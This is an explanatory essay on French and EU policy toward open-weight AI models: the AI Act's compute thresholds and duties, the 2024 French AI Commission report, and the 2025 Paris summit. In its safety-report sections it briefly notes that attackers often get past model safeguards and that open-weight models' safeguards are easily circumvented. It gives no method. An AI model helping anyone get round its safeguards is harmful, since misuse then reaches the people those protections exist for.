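Mistral has not published how many tokens it used to train Mistral Large 2, but the 13.6 trillion needed to reach the limit of 10^25 operations was not unusual by then. Meta trained Llama 3.1, which came out the same week, on more than 15 trillion. Training its largest version, which has 405 billion parameters, took over 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Under the limit of 10^26 in Spain's draft, a model the size of Mistral Large 2 would have needed about 136 trillion tokens to fall under the stricter rules. Lowering the limit to 10^25 in December 2023 brought Mistral's next generation of models within reach of those rules.

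Many newer models have a design called mixture of experts. The developer divides much of the network into parallel blocks, the experts, and a small component called a router sends each token through only a few of them. The formula then counts the parameters that are active for each token instead of the total. Mistral Large 3 has about 675 billion parameters, of which about 41 billion are active at a time:

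| | Parameters in the formula | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 (dense) | 123 billion | 13.6 trillion |
| Mistral Large 3 (mixture of experts) | 41 billion | 41 trillion |
| The same model if it were dense | 675 billion | 2.5 trillion |

A developer can thus build a model more than five times the size of Mistral Large 2 and train it on three times as much text before it reaches the threshold. The results are approximate because they omit the router and some other calculations, which add a little compute, and the compute spent on fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, which the law also counts.

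Technical progress weakens the case for a fixed compute threshold in two ways. France complained that the threshold of 10^25 operations was too low, and as computing power gets cheaper, it does cover more models that are no longer near the frontier. But more efficient designs also let developers reach a given capability with fewer operations, so a dangerous model may stay below the threshold. The Act addresses both problems. A developer above the threshold can try to show that its model does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing one, based on factors such as its capabilities and number of business users.

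The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, which the Council and Parliament can veto but cannot rewrite. Spain's draft had instead provided for implementing acts, in which the member states take part more directly. The final law therefore gave France less influence over the threshold, which was the number it most wanted to change.

### Why the exemption stops at systemic risk

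Article 53 is mainly about information. If a developer publishes its model's weights and explains the architecture, outsiders can find out much of what the technical documentation would contain, so waiving the documentation requirement makes some sense. But publishing a dangerous model doesn't make it safer, so under the recitals, openness is not enough to exempt a model with systemic risk.

The provider of such a model has four more duties under Article 55. It must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents to the authorities; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. Until harmonised technical standards exist, it can show that it complies by following an approved code of practice or by demonstrating what the law, as quoted in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, calls "alternative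 adequate means of compliance".

The Act applies the same four duties to open and closed models without saying how developers of open models should adapt them. Testing works as well for an open model as for a closed one if the developer does it before publication. Incident reporting is harder, because the developer can't see what happens on other people's machines and has to rely on users and the press. Security against theft matters while the weights are secret but has little purpose once anyone can download them.

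Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the computing threshold or learning that it will. Since developers plan their computing needs long before a training run ends, the notice can arrive before the model is finished. According to the recitals, this is especially valuable for models that the developer means to publish, because compliance may be harder to ensure after release. The Act doesn't require developers to get the Commission's permission before publishing a model.

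### What the Commission can do after release

Article 93 allows the Commission to ask a provider to comply with its duties or to reduce a risk found in an evaluation. The Commission can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Before making a request, it may open a structured dialogue with the provider, and it can make binding any commitments the provider offers there.

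The providers' duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and request the measures in Article 93. If a provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025, such as Mistral Large 2, have until August 2027 to comply.

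A company can recall a closed model by switching off the service, but it is unclear what recalling an open model would mean. The Act defines a recall only for AI systems, as getting them returned, taken out of service or disabled, and a provider cannot do any of these to a file on someone else's computer. The provider could delete the official download, ask sites such as Hugging Face to remove copies, and warn users. National authorities could act against European companies that sell products built on the model. These steps would reduce the number of new users, and law-abiding companies would probably stop using the model, but an attacker could keep using a saved copy.

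The power to restrict availability is more useful because the Commission can use it before the weights are published. During Mistral's preview of Large 4, the Commission could in principle have asked the company not to publish the weights. It would have needed convincing evidence within about three weeks, which is a short time to evaluate a frontier model from scratch.

### How much of the non-paper survived

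The French, German and Italian proposal, Spain's draft and the final law differ most on these points:

| | Non-paper, 18 November 2023 | Spanish draft, 28 November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for every model | A model card | Evaluation, documentation, copyright policy, training summary, marking of generated content | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary |
| Stricter tier | None | Above 10^26 operations, or 10,000 business users | Above 10^25 operations, or by Commission decision |
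| Role of codes | In place of legal duties | A way to show compliance | A way to show compliance |
| Open models | Not mentioned | Governments asked whether they would accept an exemption | Exempt from documentation below the stricter tier |

The Act went against both of France's principles. It regulates models as well as their uses, and it has two tiers. The codes remained only as an aid to complying with the law. The three governments had envisioned a European body that would check model cards. This became an AI Office inside the Commission, which can demand access to a model.

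In practice France lost less than that. Parliament had wanted risk assessment, independent experts and quality management for every foundation model, but the final law requires none of these below the threshold. A small open developer has to publish its weights with information on the model's design and use, roughly the model card proposed in the non-paper, and meet the two copyright duties. The year between the start of the duties and the start of enforcement is similar to the proposed observation period, although the Commission can impose a fine without waiting for repeated breaches.

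The Act came fairly close to what France had asked for as it applied to Mistral in December 2023, when the company was releasing small open models. It fell short of what France wanted for the larger company Mistral hoped to become. A Mistral model that matched OpenAI's would almost certainly cross the threshold, and publishing its weights would then not exempt it from any of the Act's obligations.

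## The case for open models that France built in 2024, and the objections

While French diplomats were fighting the AI Act's duties on foundation models, an expert commission that the government had appointed in September 2023 was preparing a national AI strategy. The economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, a former telecoms executive, chaired it. Its report, the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024), came out on 13 March 2024, the day the European Parliament approved the Act. In it, the commission argued at length for open models, which the French non-paper of November 2023 had not mentioned.

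Some members of the AI Commission had a stake in its position on open models, including Yann LeCun of Meta, Arthur Mensch of Mistral, and Cédric O. Meta and Mistral were the two Western companies that the Commission named as publishing partly open models. In *AI impact, futures stakes, and governance* (2024), Gaël Varoquaux, a machine-learning researcher who also sat on the Commission, counted eight technology executives, four academics and three people from civil society among its fifteen members. They served in a personal capacity, held hearings with 600 experts and stakeholders, and approved the report by what they called a majority consensus.

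### What the AI Commission recommended

The AI Commission concluded that open foundation models were not significantly riskier than closed ones. It expected the two kinds to coexist, and it neither opposed closed models nor wanted a "protected garden" for open developers. It asked for better access to data and for legal certainty, so that someone who contributes to a model is not liable for what a company later does with it. It wanted public money to go to components that no company wants to publish, such as versions of models tuned for rare languages.

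On existential risk, the AI Commission wrote that AI capable of threatening humanity was "still hypothetical" and might never appear. It said this prospect could not be the main basis of French policy, but called for vigilance and for a national capacity to evaluate the most advanced systems. The Commission was careless in presenting the opposing case. It described the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but cited the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause in AI development instead. It also reported a poll in which 68 percent of French people favoured such a pause.

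The whole plan would cost €27 billion over five years. These are the recommendations that matter most for open models:

| Recommendation | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| Support the open AI ecosystem and inspection by third parties | €0 |
| Build public evaluation of AI systems | €15 million |
| Connect AI developers with holders of cultural data | €35 million |
| Start a diplomatic initiative for global AI governance | €300 million |
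| Make France and Europe a centre of computing power | €1 billion |
| Strengthen the state's own digital capacity | €5.5 billion |
| Develop a European industry for AI chips | €7.7 billion |

The AI Commission attached no dedicated funding to its recommendation on openness. It allotted less than 0.1 percent of the total to evaluation, which it relied on to spot new dangers. The diplomatic initiative was meant to lead to a World AI Organization with the power to set binding standards, but the Commission did not explain how these would apply to published weights. It also proposed an international fund for public-interest AI, with about €500 million a year for open services, independent research and similar projects. If the whole €300 million went to this fund, France would be paying 12 percent of the fund's budget.

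### Dependence on American suppliers

The AI Commission cited figures to show how much France depended on the United States. One American company had 80 percent of the world market for graphics processor design, which produces the chips that train most models. Three American companies took 80 percent of the growth in French cloud spending. In a ranking of the 30 most accurate foundation models, only three of the twelve developers were European.

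Two of these three figures are about chips and cloud services, which open weights do not provide. The French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, noted in *Opinion 24-A-05* (June 2024) that a company that downloads a model still needs enough computing power to adapt it. Researchers can use the public supercomputer Jean Zay for free if they publish their work, but it was adding 1,456 chips from the American company Nvidia when developers were training the largest models on tens of thousands. Users also get access for only a few weeks or months at a time, so they cannot run a commercial service on it. One company told the authority that many French start-ups train their models on a public machine and then turn to private providers, including Amazon's cloud business, AWS, "which benefits greatly".

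Open weights protect a customer against the model's supplier, but a French hospital that runs Meta's Llama on its own machines will still eventually want a newer model and newer chips. The AI Commission's budget fits this reading, since nearly all its money for technological independence went to hardware and companies.

Foreign observers suspected that France's argument for independence was really about protecting Mistral. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, wrote in July that France would have to convince possible allies that its concerns were genuine and went beyond its own would-be champions. It added that France could not simply deny the risks, because both the public and experts favored caution.

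### Competition

The AI Commission supported the claim that openness helps new companies by citing Wright and colleagues (2023), who found that countries contributing more to open-source software create more and better start-ups. That finding may well hold for companies that build on models, but it is little evidence about companies that want to train them. Two people with laptops can write useful software, whereas training GPT-4 cost more than $78 million, according to an estimate quoted by the competition authority.

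The competition authority drew this distinction after an inquiry that it opened on its own initiative and in which it heard Google, Microsoft and Mistral. It found that open weights help companies, public bodies and researchers who could never afford to train a foundation model. Developers had released only hundreds of foundation models, but users were publishing tens of thousands of adapted models a month on Hugging Face. Published weights are of little use to a company that wants to train a competing model from scratch, because it has to produce its own. It would learn more from the training code and data, which developers seldom release.

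The authority also described how a developer can use openness against competitors. Llama 2's licence required very large services to ask Meta for permission, and other licences can forbid people to build competing models. A company can also publish its models until customers depend on them, then close the next version. The authority cited Android, Google's open-source operating system for phones, as a precedent. Google let manufacturers install its app store and search only if they agreed not to sell devices running unapproved versions of Android, and the European Commission fined Google for abusing its dominant position.

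Two years later the authority studied AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. According to PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk*, the authority found that open weights and APIs had made this market much easier to enter, but that growing in it remained hard. Respondents repeatedly named Mistral as the only European alternative of any scale. Open models had brought in more small competitors but had little effect on the leading companies.

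### Scrutiny by researchers

The AI Commission expected openness to make models safer, because outsiders could evaluate them and help fix their faults. It drew on the history of open-source software such as Linux, which runs most of the world's servers and whose code anyone can inspect.

A model's weights are much harder to inspect than code, because a programmer can read a line of Linux and see what it does but can't read a trillion numbers that way. The AI Commission accepted that proper inspection also requires knowledge of the training methods and data, but most companies that call their models open withhold the data. The competition authority warned that the lack of an agreed definition of "open" encouraged "open-washing". It suggested more precise criteria, which would let developers compete on how open their models are.

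With weights alone, researchers can still study a model's internal activity, which most APIs hide, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. If they find a bias, though, they often cannot trace it to its source. If they find a dangerous flaw, the developer can publish a corrected version, but people who want the flaw can keep the old one. The comparison with Linux fails here because server owners normally want the repair.

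### Use in public administration

The AI Commission gave examples from the French state as evidence. Officials could not safely ask ChatGPT to summarize a confidential memo to a minister, and some ministries had banned foreign coding assistants for fear of leaks. In autumn 2023 the government had launched Albert, a shared tool that summarizes texts in administrative language. Each public service could adapt it with its own data, and staff at France services counters, where people get help with paperwork, were to test it in 2024. The tax administration had LLaMandement, a tool for processing amendments to the finance bill.

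LLaMandement is an adapted version of Meta's Llama. Because Llama's weights are open, a French ministry got a confidential tool without training a model from scratch or sending data to Meta. But an American model served the ministry as well as a French one would have, so the state's interest in open models can differ from that of French industry.

The examples came without measurements of cost or quality, and confidentiality doesn't strictly require open weights. A supplier can install a closed model on the customer's servers under contract, as Mistral does. An open licence also lets the state change the model and switch hosting companies without asking permission. But the state needs machines and engineers to do either, and the AI Commission complained that the state's hosting was fragmented and that digital projects had received only 3 percent of state investment in 2019.

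### French and other languages

English texts made up 93 percent of the training data of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The AI Commission worried that such models would spread American cultural references. As an example, it said that a French person would credit Clément Ader with the first aeroplane flight, while ChatGPT would credit the Wright brothers, even when asked in France. Most aviation historians also credit the Wright brothers, so the example was not the best choice, but the concern is reasonable for subjects like law, literature and school history.

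France had a few projects to point to. Researchers at the engineering school CentraleSupélec had trained CroissantLLM, a French-English model, on Jean Zay. The start-up Pleias, with support from the culture ministry and DINUM, had published Common Corpus, a multilingual collection of more than 500 billion words.

However, a model learns French from French text, whether or not its developer publishes the weights. Mistral advertised its closed model, Mistral Large, as fluent in French. If a company publishes weights but hides its data, outsiders can't check how much French the model was trained on. France's AI Commission also admitted that protecting cultural works helps French culture economically but limits the presence of French in AI models. Releasing models under open licences does not resolve how much publishers and authors should be paid for their texts.

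The language argument is stronger for Breton than for French, because companies have little reason to serve Breton's few speakers. With open weights, a university can adapt a model to Breton itself if it can collect enough text.

### Weights that nobody can withdraw

The AI Commission judged the danger of open models by comparing them with what was already available. On biological weapons, it relied on a study by the American research organization RAND, in which some teams planned attacks using only the internet and others also used a language model. The plans made with a model were not significantly better. The AI Commission accepted that open models could cut the cost of producing disinformation by 70 percent, and that they made it easier to create sexual images of people without their consent. But models that could do these things were already widely available online, so it concluded that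 restricting new ones would not reduce the risk.

That reasoning works for abilities that published models already have, but not for the first open model with a dangerous ability that no earlier one had, because nobody can withdraw the weights after release. RAND's result also applies only to the models it tested, which dated from 2023 or earlier. The competition authority was more concerned about misuse than the AI Commission. It noted that models behind an API generally come with security filters, while malicious users can use open ones to produce child sexual abuse material or disinformation.

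The broadest review of the evidence is the International AI Safety Report, which the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio chairs. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and recommended judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add beyond that of existing technology. This was much the same test as the AI Commission's, but the facts have since changed. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published in November, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. It also gave the French side some support, because it reported that skilled attackers who had ten attempts could still get past models' safeguards about half the time. Keeping weights secret therefore does not guarantee that a model won't be misused.

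The newest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared on 3 February 2026. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, it finds that misuse is harder to prevent and trace when the weights are open. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* adds that open-weight models are particularly vulnerable to having their safeguards circumvented. Bengio and colleagues also see large benefits. A summary in the newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As lists adaptation to minority languages, local uses, and keeping sensitive data on one's own device. The AI Commission made the same three arguments, which appear here alongside a warning that developers cannot recall published weights.

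The new evidence on biology is the hardest to reconcile with the French conclusion of 2024. In 2025 major developers released models with stronger safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Some of those safeguards run on the developer's servers, so a downloaded model would not include them. If open models reach the same abilities within a year, the world has less than a year to prepare for their use without that protection. The 2026 edition also covers specialized biological tools. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that 23 percent of the best-performing tools have high potential for misuse and that 61.5 percent of those, or about one in seven of the best tools, are fully open source. Only 3 percent of 375 tools surveyed had any safeguards. Many of these tools are not general-purpose models, so rules for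 chatbots would not cover them.

The AI Commission saw nothing to suggest that AI would permanently favour cybercriminals over defenders, provided the defenders used it too. That may still prove true, but AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* describes underground markets selling ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attacker needs.

### Where French experts disagreed

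LeCun and Mensch both doubted the premise of the extinction debate. LeCun has argued that language models will not lead to superhuman intelligence, and that a few companies controlling AI is a greater danger than open publication. Mensch told The New York Times in April 2024 that he did not believe in artificial general intelligence, the idea of a machine that can match people at everything. Both men worked for companies that gained from open models, but LeCun had held his view for years and had a scientific argument for it.

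In a draft reply, *Counter-Expertise to the AI Commission Report*, critics called the AI Commission's work unscientific, saying it disregarded many AI experts without giving reasons. The draft left the number of supporting experts blank, so it is poor evidence of how many people agreed. The complaint is partly fair. The Commission gave reasons for its view of biological and cyber risks, but it dismissed loss of control over AI in a few sentences.

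The Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a safety organization founded in Paris in 2024, takes that risk much more seriously. In September 2025 it helped launch an international call for governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026, and it later criticized the declaration that France backed that autumn. A red line on model capabilities would apply to both open and closed models, but it would constrain open developers more because they cannot correct a mistake after release.

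Not everyone fits into one of these camps. Varoquaux helped create scikit-learn, one of the most widely used open-source libraries for machine learning, and sat on the AI Commission with LeCun and Mensch. The 2026 safety report by Bengio and colleagues also lists him as a contributor.

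## February 2025: the Paris AI Action Summit

Anne Bouverot, who had co-chaired the French AI Commission, organised the international summit that Macron hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The Commission had argued for open models in France, and the summit was a chance to persuade other governments. The governments that signed the final statement named open models as a focus but made no commitments on them.

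### From Bletchley to Paris

Britain held the first summit in the series at Bletchley Park in November 2023, with about 100 participants and a narrow focus on the risks of the most advanced models. In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the EU warned that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". France joined the declaration less than three weeks before it circulated its non-paper against binding duties on foundation models. These positions were consistent because the Bletchley countries set no rules and spoke favourably of "codes of conduct".

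South Korea hosted the second summit in May 2024. It had already left "safety" out of the event's name, and the governments in Seoul added innovation and inclusivity to their aims. Sixteen companies, including Mistral, promised to publish, before the Paris summit, their plans for managing severe risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves. For a company that publishes weights, that could mean holding a model back, but no government could enforce the promise.

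France called its own event the AI Action Summit and made it much bigger. CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*, an analysis from an American think tank, counts more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. That made agreement harder, but it suited a host that wanted investors to come. India co-chaired. According to the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025), the programme had five themes:

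- public service AI
- the future of work
- innovation and culture
- trust in AI
- global governance of AI

The summit had no separate theme for safety, which came mostly under "trust". More than 800 people had prepared the themes in working groups since the summer of 2024.

Bouverot explained the approach to the foreign affairs committee of the Assemblée nationale five days before the opening. She wanted to make AI concrete, with examples from health, industry, climate and education, and to put France and Europe "on the world map" of AI. She said France was betting on open source and its own talent in response to American and Chinese advances. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025) also records her describing a "third way" between the two powers, built on smaller open models made for specific uses.

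The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong open-weight model a few weeks earlier, and Bouverot took it as proof that openness lets newcomers enter the field more cheaply. Julien Nocetti, a foreign ministry adviser speaking for himself, cautioned that DeepSeek had not published all its data and that states can use open-source projects for political or strategic ends. Benoît Tabaka of Google France said his company had kept its most powerful model, Gemini, closed to control how people used it, and had released a separate open model, Gemma. His remark is relevant to Bouverot's third way. If France's open models stay small and specialised, the question of dangerous capabilities may hardly arise, but her argument does not cover the large general-purpose models that Mistral wanted to build.

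### INESIA, the evaluation institute

France created a body to test advanced models, the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA). Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI and digital affairs, inaugurated it on 31 January 2025, ten days before the summit. The national testing laboratory lists INESIA's missions as evaluating the reliability and performance of models, securing advanced models, and supporting regulation (LNE, 2025). INESIA joined an international network of about ten AI safety institutes, including the American and British ones.

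INESIA is an arrangement between four existing public bodies: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms, and LNE, which brought experience from more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems, many of them for language processing and robotics. The secretariat-general for defence and national security runs INESIA with the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise. According to Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy*, INESIA has no legal personality, so it cannot employ people or sign contracts in its own name. It also had no power to demand a model from a company or to delay a release. If Mistral had planned to publish a dangerous model in 2025, INESIA could have tested it only with Mistral's cooperation or after the weights were released.

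ANSSI contributed a paper, *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk approach*, which 19 international partners co-signed. ANSSI describes it as covering cyber risks to AI systems. This is useful to organisations that install a model, such as hospitals, but the use of models to carry out attacks is a separate problem.

### What Macron and Vance said

Macron closed the first day with a speech to investors and entrepreneurs, whose text the government published as *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). He announced €109 billion of private investment in France, much of it for data centres, and said "we are back in the race". His main selling point was electricity. Donald Trump had promised to "drill, baby, drill", and Macron answered that in France "there is no need to drill, it's just 'plug, baby, plug'". He said that nuclear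 plants produced more than 75 percent of French electricity, which was too high, since they produced about two thirds in 2024. But the surplus he described was real. France had exported about 90 terawatt-hours that year, and

90 terawatt-hours ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 10.3 gigawatts.

On average, that would supply ten one-gigawatt data centres, which were then among the largest that companies were planning. Less would be available on cold winter evenings, when French households use the most electricity.

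Macron promised to "simplify" regulation and said that France and Europe had to "synchronize with the rest of the world". He wanted to handle data centres and market authorisations like the rebuilding of Notre-Dame, with a fixed deadline and one person in charge. Much of this concerned permits and clinical trials. He did not name the AI Act or say which of its duties he would drop. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reports that in his closing address the next day he again favoured cutting red tape, but said that people would reject AI they could not trust, so some regulation was necessary.

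JD Vance, the American vice-president, began his speech that same day by saying "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", and later said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to The Spectator's transcript. He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and said he was glad to hear a "deregulatory flavor" in the conference. He attacked two EU laws in particular, the Digital Services Act on online platforms and the GDPR on personal data (Vance 2025, *Remarks*). He also said that Washington "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments tightening the rules on American technology companies.

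Vance and Macron both wanted fewer rules, but for opposing industrial reasons. Vance intended the most powerful systems to be built in the United States with American chips and sold to other countries. Macron urged European companies to buy European, and praised an agreement that Peugeot and Citroën had just reached with Mistral. Removing all of Europe's AI rules would have resolved Vance's complaint without leading European companies to buy European.

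Open models had little place in either speech. Macron's speech of 10 February does not mention them, even though five days earlier his envoy had called open source France's bet. He spoke of an "open world", by which he meant working with American, Chinese and Indian companies. The next day he asked for "just and open access to these innovations for the entire planet", quoted in The Express Tribune's *France's Macron calls for equal access to AI for all nations* (2025). This was not a commitment to published weights, since a country can have open access to a closed model through an API. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, did list the power of open source among Europe's strengths, according to CSIS.

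Vance praised America's "open regulatory environment", which again is a different matter from open models. He came closer to the subject when he warned about cheap technology from authoritarian regimes, saying that partnering with them meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He named no company, but DeepSeek's free model had just caused a 17 percent fall in Nvidia's share price. The warning applies more to a chatbot hosted in China than to downloaded weights, which a French company can run on a machine with no connection to China. The company would still have to worry about slanted answers to political questions, a problem Bouverot had raised with the deputies.

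### The final statement

The summit's main text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, covers only civilian uses of AI. The version published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists 60 signatories: 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission. Other counts range from 57 to 61. All 27 EU members signed, as did China, India, Japan and Brazil. The EU governments had approved the statement in advance as a non-binding instrument, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025).

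Open models appear once in the summit statement, in a sentence about principles. The signatories wrote that their actions rest on science, solutions and policy standards, and described the solutions as "focusing on open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks". The phrase does not commit the signatories to publish, fund, protect or test anything. The condition at the end also lets every government keep its own rules. The EU could apply the AI Act, China could keep its censorship, and a country that banned open weights altogether could say it was complying with its own framework.

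The summit statement does not define "open". One of its priorities is AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", where "open" could equally mean open to everyone or open to download. Governments could therefore sign whether they accepted only fully open-source models as open or also accepted models under Meta's restricted licence.

On competition, the signatories wanted to help innovation by creating the right conditions for it and "avoiding market concentration driving industrial recovery and development". A comma seems to be missing after "concentration", because as written the phrase means that concentration drives the recovery. The aim of avoiding concentration matches the French argument that a few American companies have too much power. But the governments proposed no measure against it, such as merger control or shared computing power for small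 companies. The closest they came was a platform for public-interest AI, which a group of founding members launched at the summit as Current AI.

The Bletchley Declaration makes a useful comparison because 23 of its 29 original signatories also signed in Paris.

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Risks of "frontier" models | Access, innovation, work, energy and cooperation |
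| Severe harm | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Not mentioned |
| Dangers named | Misuse, loss of control, cyberattacks, biotechnology, disinformation | Information integrity |
| Developers | "Particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing | No responsibilities; earlier voluntary commitments "noted" |
| Governments | Build capacity for testing, support a research network on frontier safety | Observatories on energy and jobs, a platform for public-interest AI |
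| Regulation | "Pro-innovation and proportionate", based on risk | Standards in line with international frameworks |
| Open models | Not mentioned | A focus, within each country's rules |
| Market concentration | Not mentioned | To be avoided |

The words "safe" and "safety" occur six times in the Paris statement. Its signatories say that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", and they commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits. CSIS therefore slightly overstates the change when it writes that the concept of safety "seems to have disappeared" from the official documents. But the signatories left out the specifics. At Bletchley, governments had said which models worried them, what might go wrong and what developers should do about it. In Paris, they called for "global reflection" on safety along with ten or so other subjects. They did not mention the *International AI Safety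 Report*, which Britain had commissioned at Bletchley for these discussions.

The Bletchley Declaration was not binding either, and it included the qualifiers "as appropriate" and "where appropriate". But its duty to test would have applied to any frontier developer, whether or not it published its weights. In that respect, the text France signed in 2023 came closer to limiting open models than the one it signed in 2025, although it did not name them.

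### Why the United States and Britain refused

The British government explained on the day why it had not signed the statement, and repeated its reasons in July in answer to a question from the House of Lords. The minister, Twycross (2025), wrote that Britain agreed with much of the statement but found that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". Britain did sign other summit texts on sustainability and cybersecurity.

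Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the text the government disagreed with (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). He had a point, since the official complaint is about what the text leaves out. If the government had only wanted more on security, it could have signed and said so. Britain may also have wanted to avoid a public split with Washington, but its stated reason is at least consistent with its decision days later to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

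The United States declined to explain itself, according to the Law Gazette, but CSIS reports that it disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The two governments therefore apparently had different objections, one that the statement was too weak and the other that it was too political. Neither is known to have objected to the phrase on open models, which suggests that the phrase committed signatories to little.

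Four other Bletchley countries are missing from the Paris list: Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines. Wildeford's *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* counts them as further evidence that the text had divided the international community, but none of them is known to have publicly refused to sign.

### Safety researchers and the organisers

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called the failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". He was reacting to a 30 January draft that the newsletter Transformer had leaked (Transformer, *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*). The final version leaves out the same risks, so his criticism still applies. Yoshua Bengio wrote that the science required leaders to take major risks "much more seriously" and that the summit had missed the opportunity (Axios, *"Don't miss out" replaces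 "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*, 2025).

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement published by the company. Among other things, he asked governments to measure how AI is changing the labour market, which was a modest request and easy to meet. The Paris signatories planned a network of observatories for roughly that purpose. Amodei's company sells closed models and gains if governments worry about open ones, but Russell and Bengio, who are academics, made much the same criticism.

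Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Euronews that the statement was weak on security and that "this weakness led countries not to sign". That is a fair explanation of Britain's refusal, but not of the United States'. The US vice-president had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris, and his government was unlikely to sign a text with stronger safety commitments. With such a text, France might have gained Britain's signature but would probably have lost those of some of the other 58 states.

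"It is high time that we move from science fiction to the real world", Bouverot said at the opening, according to China Daily's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025). The remark is unfair to the researchers who had just published a long review of evidence on misuse, but makes more sense as a reply to those who wanted summits to discuss little besides extinction. Many people outside the French government shared her impatience. A contributor to Tech Policy Press was pleased that the summit had "largely ignored these far-fetched risks". In *The Paris AI Summit*, the Oxford ethicists Tasioulas, Cofone and Green also welcomed the move away from existential threats, but thought the summit had missed its chance to agree on governance. Müller and Spielkamp, in *AI Action Summit in Paris*, credited it with bringing the sustainability of AI into international politics.

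Chappaz defended the outcome before the same parliamentary committee in March. She called the summit an "immense success" and said that Britain, which had helped prepare it, might still change its position. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2025), she also told deputies that participants had signed a joint declaration to govern the use of algorithms in sensitive areas. If she meant the leaders' statement, it contains no such commitment. She described the AI Act as a law about "the uses of AI and not the technology itself". This had been the French position in 2023, but the Act's chapter on general-purpose models contradicts it.

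Supporters of open source were happier with the summit than safety researchers were. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, called it a milestone for open AI and contrasted it with Bletchley, where it felt that people had treated openness as a danger. Before Bletchley, Mozilla had organised an open letter, signed by Yann LeCun among others, arguing that openness makes AI safer. Mozilla was right about the change of mood. Ministers and executives in Paris talked about open models as an opportunity, and public-interest AI was on the official programme. The change on paper was smaller, because the governments in Paris made no promises to support open models, which the governments at Bletchley had not criticised.

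### Did France put innovation ahead of safety?

Much of the summit's programme covered work, culture, energy and access for poorer countries, none of which is mainly about competition. Mark Scott therefore somewhat overstated the shift when he concluded, in DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), that the summit had turned "almost exclusively" to competition. The week also included scientific days, and loss of human control came up at several side events, but leaders did not have to attend these. CSIS notes that the companies that had kept their Seoul promises did not present their safety plans at the summit and showed new products instead.

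The critics are right about the text's treatment of severe risks. France and India, which led the drafting, could have built on the Bletchley wording but left it out. Von der Leyen presented this as a natural next step. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), she said that past summits had laid "the groundwork for AI safety", whereas "this Summit is focused on action". Her argument is unconvincing because governments had not finished the groundwork. In February 2025, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply, and France's own testing institute was ten days old.

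Macron called the €109 billion France's equivalent of Stargate, the $500 billion American data-centre project, according to Piquard's *IA : avec l’annonce de « 109 milliards d’euros d’investissements » privés*. Per head he was about right. The United States has five times as many people, so the French equivalent would be $100 billion, and €109 billion was then worth about $112 billion. But Stargate was a single project, while Macron's figure combined pledges from many investors. Some of the largest came from the United Arab Emirates and the Canadian fund manager Brookfield, and one of the data centres was to be Mistral's.

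The €109 billion came from private investors, who would not have put it into model evaluation, so it does not show how the French state ranked its priorities. The government budgeted about a hundredth as much, €1.1 billion, for its AI strategy in 2023–2025, according to the Cour des comptes (2025), the national audit office. That was a third less than it had announced, and by the end of June 2025 it had used 35 percent of the budget, or about €385 million.

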